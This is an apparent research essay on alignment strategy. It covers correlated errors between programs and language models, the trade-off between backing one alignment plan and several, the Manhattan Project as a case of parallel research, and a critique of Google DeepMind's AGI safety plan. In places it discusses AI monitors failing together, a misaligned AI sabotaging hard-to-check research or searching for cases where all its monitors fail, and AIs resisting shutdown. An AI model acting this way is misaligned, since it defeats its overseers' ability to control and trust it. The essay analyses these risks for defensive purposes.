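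Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with the others. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

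Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. A shared education doesn't explain this, since all the common faults found in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities. The student with the most professional experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as the others.

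About half of the faults involved more than one program, and these tended to be subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the comparison. More than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero between them but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees.

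One explanation Knight and Leveson considered is that compilers and testing catch one-off slips, so the surviving faults are mostly ones that everybody finds hard to avoid. If alignment research works like this, fixing every failure that shows up in today's systems would improve each method but also make the methods' remaining failures more alike. This is close to Wentworth's view, though geometry mistakes are very different from flaws in an AI's goals.

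Voting among three programs still reduced failures roughly 18-fold. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives the average failure rate as 0.07% for a single program and 0.004% for a system of three. If the programs had failed independently, systems of three would have failed on only about 0.0001% of inputs, so overlapping failures made the actual rate 30 or 40 times higher. Knight and Leveson concluded that nobody should calculate the technique's reliability as though failures were independent, and they advised against relying on it where lives were at stake until there was more evidence. They did not conclude that it was useless. A NASA-led group later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption of independence.

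In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the original screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs written by different companies' agents and in different languages.

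Ron and colleagues then tried every group of three. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios, and 68% of the trios never failed. No trio failed more than 419 times, so for the average to be 131, nearly all the trios that failed must have failed close to 419 times. Voting had therefore removed almost all the individual errors, including those of one program that failed more than 10,000 times, but almost none of one block of shared failures. In the five-method example, the common cause likewise sets a minimum failure rate.

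### Whether AI models share blind spots

Several alignment proposals use one AI to rate, monitor or argue against another. They work much less well if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the AI it checks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, so that shared correct answers could not inflate the result. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. If this trend continues, the most accurate models, which developers would most want to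 use as checkers, will also be the most likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

Using a checker from a rival company may help less than it seems to, because models from different companies tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies judged which of two answers was better, and their errors had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 within Google's Gemini family. Leading models and open-weight models (those that anyone can download) shared fewer errors with each other than either group did internally, so pairing a leading model with a weaker open-weight one could help more than pairing it with another leading model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model predicted the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1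 to 0.3 for human forecasters. According to *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that answer questions about images were statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

Mixing models helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and simulated votes among the programs. Groups of five programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. Varying the wording of the instructions made almost no difference. The best pairing of models was 97% reliable, slightly below the best single model at 98%. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem permits, than on ordinary ones, which is a bad sign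 for alignment because the cases that matter most there are unusual.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying error of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the grid's contents were arranged. Two alignment methods could likewise fail on different tests and still depend on the same false assumption.

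The most important measure for a stack is how often all its layers fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proved that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine this rate, which is the problem in the five-method example. Chen also measured the rate directly by giving 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The exact ratio between the two rates is uncertain because 17 problems is a small number and an error in the answer key would look just like a mistake that every model makes.

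The harm from a shared error also depends on how the layers combine. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives. A safety system in which any one monitor can halt the AI would act on a lone correct warning and miss only what every monitor missed, but any monitor's false alarm would also halt the AI.

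These studies are most relevant to systems that combine several AI checkers. They are weaker evidence about combinations like an isolated server and an interpretability tool, which have much less in common than two chatbots trained on similar text. None of the tests involved an opponent, such as an AI searching for cases where all its monitors fail.

### Finding methods that fail differently

The single method that misses 5% beats the stack of five because it lacks their shared weakness. The common cause accounts for 10% of all cases, so a method can only get down to 5% by catching at least half of the cases that defeat the other five. But a developer could use it alongside them, so its lower miss rate is not by itself an argument for a single plan. If its misses are unrelated to theirs, all six together miss about 0.5%. If all of its misses fall among the common-cause cases, the six together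 miss 5%, and the original five add nothing.

Wentworth's objection also applies to whichever plan the field backs. If most alignment ideas fail in the same hard cases, an idea picked from the existing list will probably fail there too, and a field that had backed only that idea would have nothing else to try. The objection favours concentration if someone has already found an idea that works in those cases and can recognise that it does. Otherwise, it is at least as good a reason to look for methods with different weaknesses.

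Knight and Leveson came to a similar view about software. They noted that hardware designers work out which failures their components share and then change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance for diversity. Dung and Mai want alignment researchers to do something like this, and think that a technique with unusual weaknesses should often take priority over a more reliable one that fails where the others do. They single out debate, which nobody has yet shown to work as part of training a leading model. They would also keep some methods in reserve, so that a different way of training AIs is ready if, for example, AIs begin to resist being switched off.

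The techniques with the most distinctive weaknesses tend to be the hardest to combine. A laboratory can easily use human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering on the same model. Debate and iterated amplification are designed for an AI that learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, but companies now teach most of the abilities first. Scientist AI needs a different kind of training from the start. A laboratory may therefore have to choose between these techniques for any one system, while other researchers continue to develop the ones it rejects.

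## When does concentrating effort give a better chance than spreading it?

The best support for the premise that effort below a threshold is wasted is in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), the sequel to Yudkowsky's dialogue about passwords. In it, Amber has invested in a company whose drones will fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. The company's head, Mr. Topaz, has given no thought to people tricking the drones out of their money. Amber wants Coral, the security professional, to offer him a few tips, because she thinks raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would do a lot of good.

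Coral answers that effort tends to multiply the odds of success, not add percentage points. If the odds against Topaz are 1,000,000:1, good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000:1, which would raise his chance of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same improvement would take another project from 50% to 83%. A graph of the chance of success against effort is therefore an S-shaped logistic curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Coral advises giving up on projects at the bottom of the curve and looking for ones that start at about 15%, where hard work might raise the chance to 30% or 80%.

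Yudkowsky made up these numbers as an illustration. But if alignment is like this, a field that divides its effort among twenty approaches could leave all twenty at the bottom of the curve. Whether it should back only one depends on the shape of the curve at higher levels of effort.

### A rule for dividing effort

Suppose there are several plans, any of which would be enough if it worked, and they succeed or fail independently. Let p(x) be the chance that a plan works after x units of effort. With x₁ units on one plan and x₂ on another, the chance that at least one works is

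1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)).

Sums are easier to reason about than products, so define

h(x) = −ln(1 − p(x)).

The chance that every plan fails is then e raised to the power of minus the total h. The best division of effort has the largest total h, and every 0.69 added to that total halves the chance that every plan fails.

If h curves upward, each unit of effort on a plan adds more than the unit before it. Moving effort from a plan with less to a plan with more then always raises the total, so everything should go into one plan. If h curves downward, each unit adds less than the one before, and identical plans should get equal shares. Similarly, *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) states that parallel research is not wasteful unless increasing returns to scale outweigh the benefits of diversification.

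On a pure logistic curve, h curves upward everywhere. Take two plans that each start with odds of success a (so a = 1 means even odds), and enough effort to multiply the odds of both by k, or of one by k². The chance that both fail is

- 1 / (1 + ak)² if the plans share the effort
- 1 / ((1 + ak²)(1 + a)) if one plan gets all of it.

The second denominator is larger by a(k − 1)², which is never negative, so concentrating always gives at least as good a chance as spreading. For two projects like Topaz's with k = 5, concentrating gives 26 chances in a million and spreading gives 10. For two projects at even odds, the chances are 98.1% and 97.2%.

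Taken literally, Yudkowsky's curve favours a single plan at any budget, because enough effort on a pure logistic curve makes any plan almost certain to work. But real plans rest on assumptions, and more work will not make a false assumption true. A plan's chance of success therefore levels off at the chance that its assumptions hold. At that point h levels off too, and there starts to be a case for spreading effort across plans.

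### Two plans that might each be impossible

Suppose each plan rests on its own assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If the assumption is true, the plan's odds of success start at 1 to 1000 and double with each unit of effort. If it is false, the plan fails.

With 10 units on one plan, the odds of success are 1024 to 1000, or 50.6%, if the assumption is true. Halving this to allow for a false assumption gives 25%. Dividing the 10 units equally between two plans gives each odds of only 32 to 1000, or 3.1%. Halving that gives 1.6% each, so the chance that at least one works is about 3%.

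| Total effort | One plan | Two equal plans | Three equal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 25% | 3% | 1% |
| 20 units | 50% | 44% | 13% |
| 24 units | 50% | 64% | 28% |
| 36 units | 50% | 75% | 79% |

A single plan gains almost nothing after 20 units, because nearly all of the remaining risk is that its assumption is false. In this model, only a second plan reduces that risk.

Putting all the effort into one plan gives the best chance of success when the total is below 20.9 units. Above that, an even split between two plans is better, and a third plan becomes worthwhile at about 34 units. At 20.9 units, every way of dividing the effort between two plans gives the same 50% chance. One plan needs 10 units to have a 50% chance of success if its assumption is true, so a second becomes worthwhile when there is enough effort to bring both slightly past that point.

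Confidence in the assumptions has little effect on the crossover, which is at 20.1 units of effort if each assumption has a 10% chance of being true and at 23.3 if each has a 90% chance. Confidence mostly affects how much a second plan can add relative to the first. With unlimited effort, the second plan raises the chance of success from 10% to 19% in the first case and from 90% to 99% in the other.

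Concentrating can also give a better chance when one plan is more promising and somebody can tell which. Suppose one plan's assumption has an 80% chance of being true and the other's has 20%. With 24 units, putting everything into the better plan gives an 80% chance of success, and an even split gives 70%. If nobody can tell which plan is better, picking one at random gives 50% on average, which is worse than the even split. In the same dialogue, Yudkowsky explains why it could be hard to tell. People with good security instincts can recognise when others lack them, but Coral worries that people without those instincts cannot, so they may hire an adviser who merely sounds right. Funders choosing a single alignment plan could make the same mistake.

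### When plans overlap

In the model so far, the two plans' assumptions are unrelated. If both plans rest on the same assumption, splitting 24 units evenly gives a 48% chance of success, slightly worse than the 50% for one plan. Both teams would have to spend effort getting past the threshold, and both would still fail if the shared assumption were false. Wentworth's objection suggests this situation, since he thinks most alignment ideas fail in the same cases.

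However, the even split loses its advantage only when the two plans' assumptions overlap almost completely. At 24 units, it gives the better chance until the correlation between the assumptions reaches about 0.88. Some overlap between two plans is therefore not enough reason to reject the second one.

Assumptions can also exclude each other. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that a problem in basic research sometimes has only one right approach, which nobody knows in advance. If exactly one of our two assumptions is true, the even split at 24 units gives an 80% chance of success. Dasgupta and Maskin also argue that competing teams tend to choose projects that are too similar, because each team wants to make the discovery itself, while society benefits whichever team makes it and gains nothing from a duplicate.

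Work on one plan can also help another. Suppose 20% of the work on each plan is equally useful for the other, perhaps because both need the same tools for studying neural networks. If two plans split 20 units, each gets the benefit of 12, and their combined chance rises from 44% to 64%. Putting all 20 units into one plan gives about 50%. With only 10 units, the same overlap raises the combined chance from 3% to 6%, far below the 25% for a single plan. Overlap therefore lowers the budget at which spreading becomes the better choice, but a 20% overlap isn't enough to make spreading better when the budget is too small for one plan.

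### Starting several plans and dropping most of them

All these calculations commit the whole budget in advance. In practice, people learn things along the way.

Suppose the first two units of work on a plan reveal whether its assumption is true. A field with 20 units could start four plans at once, spend eight units testing their assumptions, and put the other 12 into a plan whose assumption proved true. This gives an 88% chance of success, compared with 50% for committing to one plan at the start. Once researchers know that a plan's assumption is true, the plan has no ceiling and the pure logistic curve applies again, so the best policy here is to spread effort first and then put the rest into one such plan.

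Testing the four plans one at a time gives a still better chance, 93%, because testing stops as soon as one passes, but it may take up to four times as long. A researcher who works on one deep plan, but tests its most doubtful assumption first and moves to another plan if that assumption fails, follows this policy. This is close to what Yudkowsky recommends for a written plan. Coral says that every start-up's business plan turns out to be wrong, but writing one shows which beliefs to test first and when to change course.

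In 1961, Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, used the development of a fighter aircraft to analyse the choice between one approach and several. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out his figures. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force can build several prototypes at once and finish only one, choosing a good design if there is one.

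The last column below adds $1 million for each month of waiting, which is the cost of delay that Nelson assumed.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| Up to three, one at a time | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m |

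Building two prototypes costs less on average than building one, even before counting delay. The second adds $10 million but reduces the chance of being stuck with a poor design from 60% to 36%, which saves $12 million on average. With delay included, building three at once is cheapest.

The last row reflects Scherer's objection that Nelson compared building one prototype with building several at once, but never considered building a second only if the first disappointed. Building them in sequence like this is the cheapest method if waiting costs less than about half a million dollars a month. Scherer had also found in earlier work that the case for working in sequence is stronger when each project teaches something useful for the next, and the case for working in parallel is stronger when simultaneous projects help each other.

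Failure can also be a reason to add approaches. In one of Scherer's examples, every project has a 5% chance of success and the planner wants a 95% chance that at least one succeeds within six periods. The cheapest schedule starts six projects in the first period and, if they all fail, seven in the second, rising to 17 in the last. It saves money because an early success makes the larger later rounds unnecessary.

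According to Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), parallel work makes most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. Alignment clearly meets the first two conditions, but it is less clear that anyone can build a cheap prototype of a plan for superhuman AI. RAND's description of the paper adds that early work must be able to reduce the uncertainty substantially.

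Two features of Nelson's example limit what it can show about alignment. Every strategy ends with a working aircraft, so the worst outcome is a late and expensive one. Each prototype also has a fixed price and a fixed chance of revealing a good design, so the model leaves out the possibility that half-funding a project would achieve almost nothing, which is what makes concentration attractive. The model is still good at showing what early information is worth.

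### Enriching uranium

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of parallel research. One kind of bomb needed uranium-235, which is hard to separate because it makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and differs in mass from the common kind by about 1%. According to the US Department of Energy's history of the project (2010), the scientists in charge had three candidate methods of separating it in May 1942: spinning the uranium in centrifuges, forcing it as a gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes, and using powerful magnets. A fourth process would avoid separating uranium by making plutonium in a reactor. The scientists could not identify a front-runner, so they recommended taking all four towards full production.

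*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes a letter in which James Conant, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, explained why it should pursue several methods at once. The methods looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays might make one of them six months or a year slower than another. Anyone who discarded some of them at that stage might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

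In the autumn of 1942 the magnetic method, led by Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, was ahead, and the committee considered committing to it alone until Conant talked them out of it. Within weeks, reviewers ranked the gas method first and doubted that Lawrence could ever make enough uranium to matter, which suggests Conant was right. Scherer notes that the rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge, for example, had been among the favourites in December 1941.

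The project did drop one approach, as Nelson's model recommends. Vibration kept breaking the test centrifuges, and the leaders cancelled the method in November 1942. According to the Nuclear Museum, Conant had already called the centrifuge the "weakest horse", but ending the work was still a long and bitter process. Poorer countries later came to prefer the centrifuge, so the leaders had rejected an approach that could work, but probably not in time for the war.

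Both surviving methods then ran into trouble. According to the Department of Energy, the magnet coils in Lawrence's plant short-circuited in late 1943, and by the end of February 1944 the plant had produced only about 200 grams of uranium at 12% enrichment. The gas plant still had no usable barrier. In 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, drew attention to another method, thermal diffusion, which the navy was developing. The project's leaders had passed over it in 1942 as too slow. Thermal diffusion could enrich uranium only slightly, but the magnetic plant would produce more if it started with slightly enriched uranium.

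The project therefore connected the plants instead of choosing one. By spring 1945, uranium went through thermal diffusion, then the gas plant, then the magnets. Lenfle argues that combining approaches is missing from Nelson's account, in which they are rivals and managers eventually keep the best. He thinks using the other plants to feed the magnets very probably saved the uranium bomb. The thermal plant, a late addition, probably deserves only a little of the credit, since Wikipedia's *S-50 (Manhattan Project)* gives an estimate that it sped up production by about a week.

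This is a counterexample to the premise that work below a threshold is wasted. Neither the thermal plant nor the gas plant, as it then was, could make bomb-grade uranium, yet the output of both was useful. Lenfle explains that all three plants made the same product at different strengths, so one plant could further enrich what another had produced. The nearest equivalent in alignment would be an AI that one method had made trustworthy enough to help develop the next, as in the chain of successors that optimists hope for. The premise is more likely to hold if alignment methods cannot build on each other in this way.

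At Los Alamos, an unfinished approach was also useful as a backup when the main plan failed. The main plan was a gun that fired one piece of plutonium into another, but Oppenheimer also had a small group working on a design that would crush a ball of plutonium with explosives. In 1944 the first plutonium from a reactor turned out to split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples, which meant the gun would have fizzled. The group was nowhere near a working bomb, but it had learned enough for Oppenheimer to reorganise the laboratory around its design within two weeks. A year later that design worked in the first nuclear test.

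The project's managers were in an unusually good position to spread their effort. They had very little time but plenty of money, and had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. When copper ran short, they borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets. They could also weigh what each plant produced and measure how enriched it was. The case provides little evidence about a field that can barely afford one approach. Nobody knows whether putting everything into Lawrence's magnets in 1942 would have produced a bomb sooner or not at all.

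### What nobody has measured

Applying the rule to alignment requires knowing how far each approach is from its threshold. In the worked example, 24 units gave a 64% chance of success when split between two plans and 50% when spent on one. If the starting odds are 1 to 1,000,000 instead of 1 to 1,000, and nothing else changes, the same 24 units give a 0.4% chance with two plans and 47% with one. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two cases for any alignment approach.

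Nor has anyone measured how much work it takes to double an approach's odds, or established that alignment effort multiplies the odds at all. Without that, there is no way to convert a number of researchers into units of effort, so nobody can say whether the field's budget is closer to 10 units or to 36. Estimates of the chance that a plan's assumptions are true do exist, but they are personal judgements. (Most plans have several assumptions, and the 50% in the example stands for the chance that all of them hold.)

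The correlation between plans is just as uncertain, because neither the experiments on shared errors nor Dung and Mai's table measured it for alignment methods. Nobody has estimated how much of the work on one approach would be useful for another.

Perhaps the most important unknown is whether early tests can identify a bad plan. Testing four plans at once gives an 88% chance only if the tests are always right. If half of the plans with false assumptions also pass, the chance falls to 63%. If all of them pass, it falls to 47%, slightly worse than backing one plan from the start, because the tests have used effort without providing any information. The sharp left turn that Soares expects would produce something like this last case. If he is right, the field loses the main benefit of starting several plans and dropping the worst. But a field committed to a single plan would not find out in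 time that it had chosen badly, so his claim does not show that anyone can choose well.

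## How likely is a long chain of steps to hold?

The main risk of a deep plan is that one false assumption can defeat it.

In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Dickens criticises Google DeepMind's plan on these grounds. Dickens thought the plan was the best from any leading AI company, but argued that it relies on eight conditions and fails if any one of them is false.

### What Google's plan needs

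*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for an AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. To prevent misuse, developers would test the AI for dangerous abilities and add safeguards as it approaches a danger threshold. The plan has two lines of defence against the AI itself working against its developers. They would first train it to pursue the right goals, with AIs helping people to judge its behaviour. They would also monitor and restrict it in case that training fails, much as a company might treat an employee it does not trust.

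Shah and colleagues state five assumptions, but three of them are precautions, namely that AI will not stop improving at the human level, that very capable AI could arrive by 2030, and that AI could speed up its own development. If any of these three is false, their job gets easier.

The plan does need the other two to be true. One, which Dickens's list omits, is that developers will keep building AI in broadly the current way. If progress under current methods stalls, there is less to protect against, but if a different approach takes over, Shah and colleagues would have to fundamentally rethink the plan. The other is approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities do not make large jumps without a large increase in computing power, data or research effort.

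| Condition in Dickens's list | Do Shah and colleagues state it? |
|---|---|
| Capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps | Yes, but relative to computing power, data and effort, not to the calendar |
| There is enough time to develop safeguards once stronger capabilities appear | Yes, as something they expect if safety research speeds up too |
| Somebody can tell what level of capability is dangerous | Yes, as a task they describe as difficult |
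| Tests reveal dangerous capabilities if they exist | Yes, provided the testers try hard enough |
| Google can align the AI that helps with alignment, or can easily spot its misalignment, or does not need to align it | Only in part, because they rely on aligning it |
| Google will spend enough of its computing power on alignment research | No, Dickens infers it |
| An AI useful enough to solve alignment is not an existential threat | No, Dickens infers it |
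| An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment | No, Dickens infers it |

There is fairly good evidence that general ability improves continuously. Shah and colleagues cite researchers who predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power the model itself needed. Individual skills improve less regularly. A few models have gone from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in a single step, though in both cases Shah and colleagues describe, the newer model had used roughly ten times more computing power, or more. They also warn that someone could find a better way to use a model after its release, suddenly giving every user new capabilities that nobody had tested for safety.

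Continuity in this sense doesn't guarantee enough time. If AIs take over AI research, research effort could multiply within months. Capabilities could then improve very fast in calendar time while staying on trend relative to effort. Shah and colleagues accept this, and conclude that AI would have to speed up safety research as well. In a fast scenario, having enough time therefore depends on trustworthy AI helpers and enough computing power to run them, which Dickens lists as separate conditions.

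The danger thresholds are hard to apply. Nobody can ethically test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with an AI's help, so developers use substitutes such as multiple-choice questions. Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. In one case, changes that included letting a model use tools and reason step by step improved its performance on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times. Developers therefore leave a safety margin below each threshold, but Shah and colleagues do not know how much effort testers should put into bringing out a model's full abilities. Missing a threshold need not lead to disaster, since monitoring may still catch the problem and users often discover abilities that the developer overlooked.

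The last four conditions in the table concern AI that helps to align later AI. Dickens treats this help as a requirement. Shah and colleagues describe it as a way to speed up their work, and they leave superintelligence to future research. But they also expect that AIs may have made human researchers obsolete by the time anyone builds superintelligence. The plan therefore needs these conditions if it is to lead all the way to an aligned superhuman AI.

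Dickens praises one of the four because any of three alternatives would be enough: Google could align the AI helper, notice easily if it was misaligned, or find that it did not need to be aligned. Shah and colleagues are less optimistic, writing that only their first line of defence, training an aligned model, makes this kind of help possible. Monitoring might prevent a misaligned AI from causing a catastrophe, but it is less likely to stop the AI from sabotaging research that people find hard to check, and it gives the AI no reason to try its best.

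### Whether Google has changed the plan

Dickens wrote most of the criticism soon after April 2025, finished it a year later, and was unsure whether the companies had changed their plans in the meantime. Google has not replaced its plan, which Shah and Farquhar (2026) still recommend in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* as the best account of their team's overall vision.

But Google has revised the rules for its danger thresholds. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that safety reviews would also cover large-scale internal use of AIs that could greatly accelerate AI research. In April 2026 Google added lower thresholds, meant to catch less extreme risks sooner. Shah and Farquhar also describe a fallback. Their team currently learns a lot from the reasoning models write before answering, and if that reasoning becomes unreadable, they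 expect to rely on monitoring and restrictions instead.

These changes make Google more likely to notice a dangerous capability in time, and they make the plan slightly broader. They leave open how much computing power Google would devote to alignment when it could use the same machines more profitably. The team is also now betting that progress in aligning current models has a good chance of carrying over to the AIs that will accelerate AI research.

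### Multiplying the conditions

Dickens gives no probabilities, but suppose the eight conditions are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all eight are true is then 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If each has an 80% chance, it falls to about 17%. For the chance that all eight are true to reach 90%, each would need a chance of about 98.7%.

If two plans each have a 43% chance of holding and depend on unrelated conditions, the chance that at least one holds rises to 68%.

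Having alternatives for each condition can help even more than having a second plan. Suppose a single plan has two independent ways to meet each of its eight conditions, and each way has a 90% chance of working. Then each condition has a 99% chance of being met, and the whole plan has a 92% chance of working. Two separate plans with the same 16 parts have only a 68% chance that at least one works, because one failure in each plan is enough to defeat both. The plan with alternatives fails only if both ways of meeting the same condition fail.

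Alternatives are most valuable at the weakest step. If that step has three independent alternatives, each with a 60% chance of working, there is a 94% chance that at least one works. If the other seven conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, having three alternatives instead of one raises the whole plan's chance of success from 29% to 45%. So it matters a good deal whether Google has three ways to get useful help from AI, as Dickens suggests, or only one.

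Dickens wants breadth at every level but thinks it matters most in the choice between entire plans. The arithmetic favours breadth inside the steps only if the alternatives are unrelated and each fits the steps before and after it, which is hard to achieve. Two ways of aligning the same AI at the same company probably share more assumptions than a technical plan and an international treaty do.

### Why multiplying can mislead

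People who favour deep plans can reasonably reply that the conditions behind the 43% figure are not independent. If eight conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold could be anywhere from 20%, if no two ever fail together, to 90%, if they always fail together.

In practice the conditions will often fail together. Suppose there is an 80% chance that alignment is fairly easy, in which case each condition has a 99% chance of being true. If alignment is hard, each has only a 54% chance. Each condition still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all eight hold is now 74%.

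The same correlation makes a second plan of this kind less useful. If each of its conditions also has a 99% chance of holding in the easy case and 54% in the hard one, adding it raises the chance of success only from 74% to 80%, compared with a rise from 43% to 68% when the conditions were independent. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the hard case, in which both plans almost certainly fail. A field in this position should look for a plan that works in the hard case, even if that plan seems less likely to succeed overall.

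Treating conditions as independent can also be too optimistic. An AI has to be strong enough to help with alignment and weak enough not to be a threat, and whatever makes one condition more likely tends to make the other less likely.

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, describes several mistakes people make when they multiply the probabilities of successive stages. His main example is an August 2015 forecast by the American statistician and election forecaster Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but Trump's chance on prediction markets was 74%.

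One error is to forget that the probability of each stage should assume all the earlier stages went well. A candidate who has survived four difficult stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the fifth should look easier than it did at the start. Yudkowsky thinks even people who know this rarely adjust enough when they are only imagining the earlier successes.

People also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who is reluctant to go above 90% for any condition will put a plan with eight conditions at about 43% and one with 20 conditions at about 12%, even if the second is just a more detailed description of the first. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

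Yudkowsky also attacked an estimate by Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied the chances of everything that has to go right in cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and had said so in a footnote. He saw no other likely route to revival, and he had wanted a high answer, since he had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up. Kaufman agreed that it is hard to adjust later probabilities enough after imagining that earlier steps succeeded. But he defended the method because businesses routinely use it to estimate how many people will get through each stage of a sale, and because it makes planners think about steps they would otherwise skip.

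Commenters on Yudkowsky's post were divided. One supported his point about imagined successes by arguing that if a frozen body survived for a very long time against the odds, cryonics had probably become large and successful, which would make most of the later steps more likely too. Others objected that calling the method a fallacy lets people dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. One commenter said the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, had used the method all the time.

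The method is sound if every stage is necessary and every probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. Dickens mostly avoids the errors, and notes that the chance of all the conditions holding together matters, not the number of conditions. The claim that any single failure defeats Google's plan is the weak point, because other safeguards may remain in place after, for example, a missed danger threshold.

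Pessimists can make the same mistake about the first critical try. Suppose 24 things will be different when an AI first becomes dangerous, and developers have a 95% chance of handling each. If those chances are independent, developers have a 29% chance of handling all 24. But the differences may come from a few common causes, so a developer who has prepared for one may be ready for several others.

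The opposite error can make broad plans look better than they are. Ten backup measures with a 10% chance each seem to give a 65% chance that at least one works, but the real figure is far lower if most of them have no chance or if all ten depend on the same assumption.

### A deep plan can be short

A deep plan need not have many steps. Good security design removes assumptions, as hashing did in the password example. A plan with only three independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding, works 73% of the time. That is slightly better than the chance that at least one of two separate plans works when each has eight such conditions. This is the strongest argument for depth if someone can find a way to do without the other five conditions.

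But removing conditions helps only if the plan doesn't need them. Merging eight conditions into three broad ones doesn't change the plan's chance of success, because each broad condition is less likely to hold than the ones it replaced. A vague plan can also look short because its author hasn't worked out the later steps. The ellipsis in Wentworth's plan could stand for any number of conditions. Google's plan looks fragile partly because it is written out in so much detail.

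Removing one assumption from a plan may make it depend more on another. Google chose methods it could apply at short notice to the AI systems it already builds, so that its plan would not depend on when powerful AI arrives. The plan therefore depends more on developers continuing to build AI in the current way. Shah and colleagues accept that this leaves out slower, more fundamental research that might provide greater safety, and they recommend investing in that too.

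### Planning by branches

Another way to deal with uncertain conditions is to ask what to do in each situation that might arise. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) does this for four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The risk ratings below are Barnett and Scher's judgements.

| Scenario | What it depends on | Risk of losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, and eventually use them | Broad political support, reliable monitoring and a halt that lasts long enough | Low |
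| US National Project: the US government races to build superintelligence and control AI development everywhere | Avoiding seven separate kinds of failure | High |
| Light-Touch: companies continue with little government involvement | Fairly easy alignment, and defences that keep up with new weapons | High |
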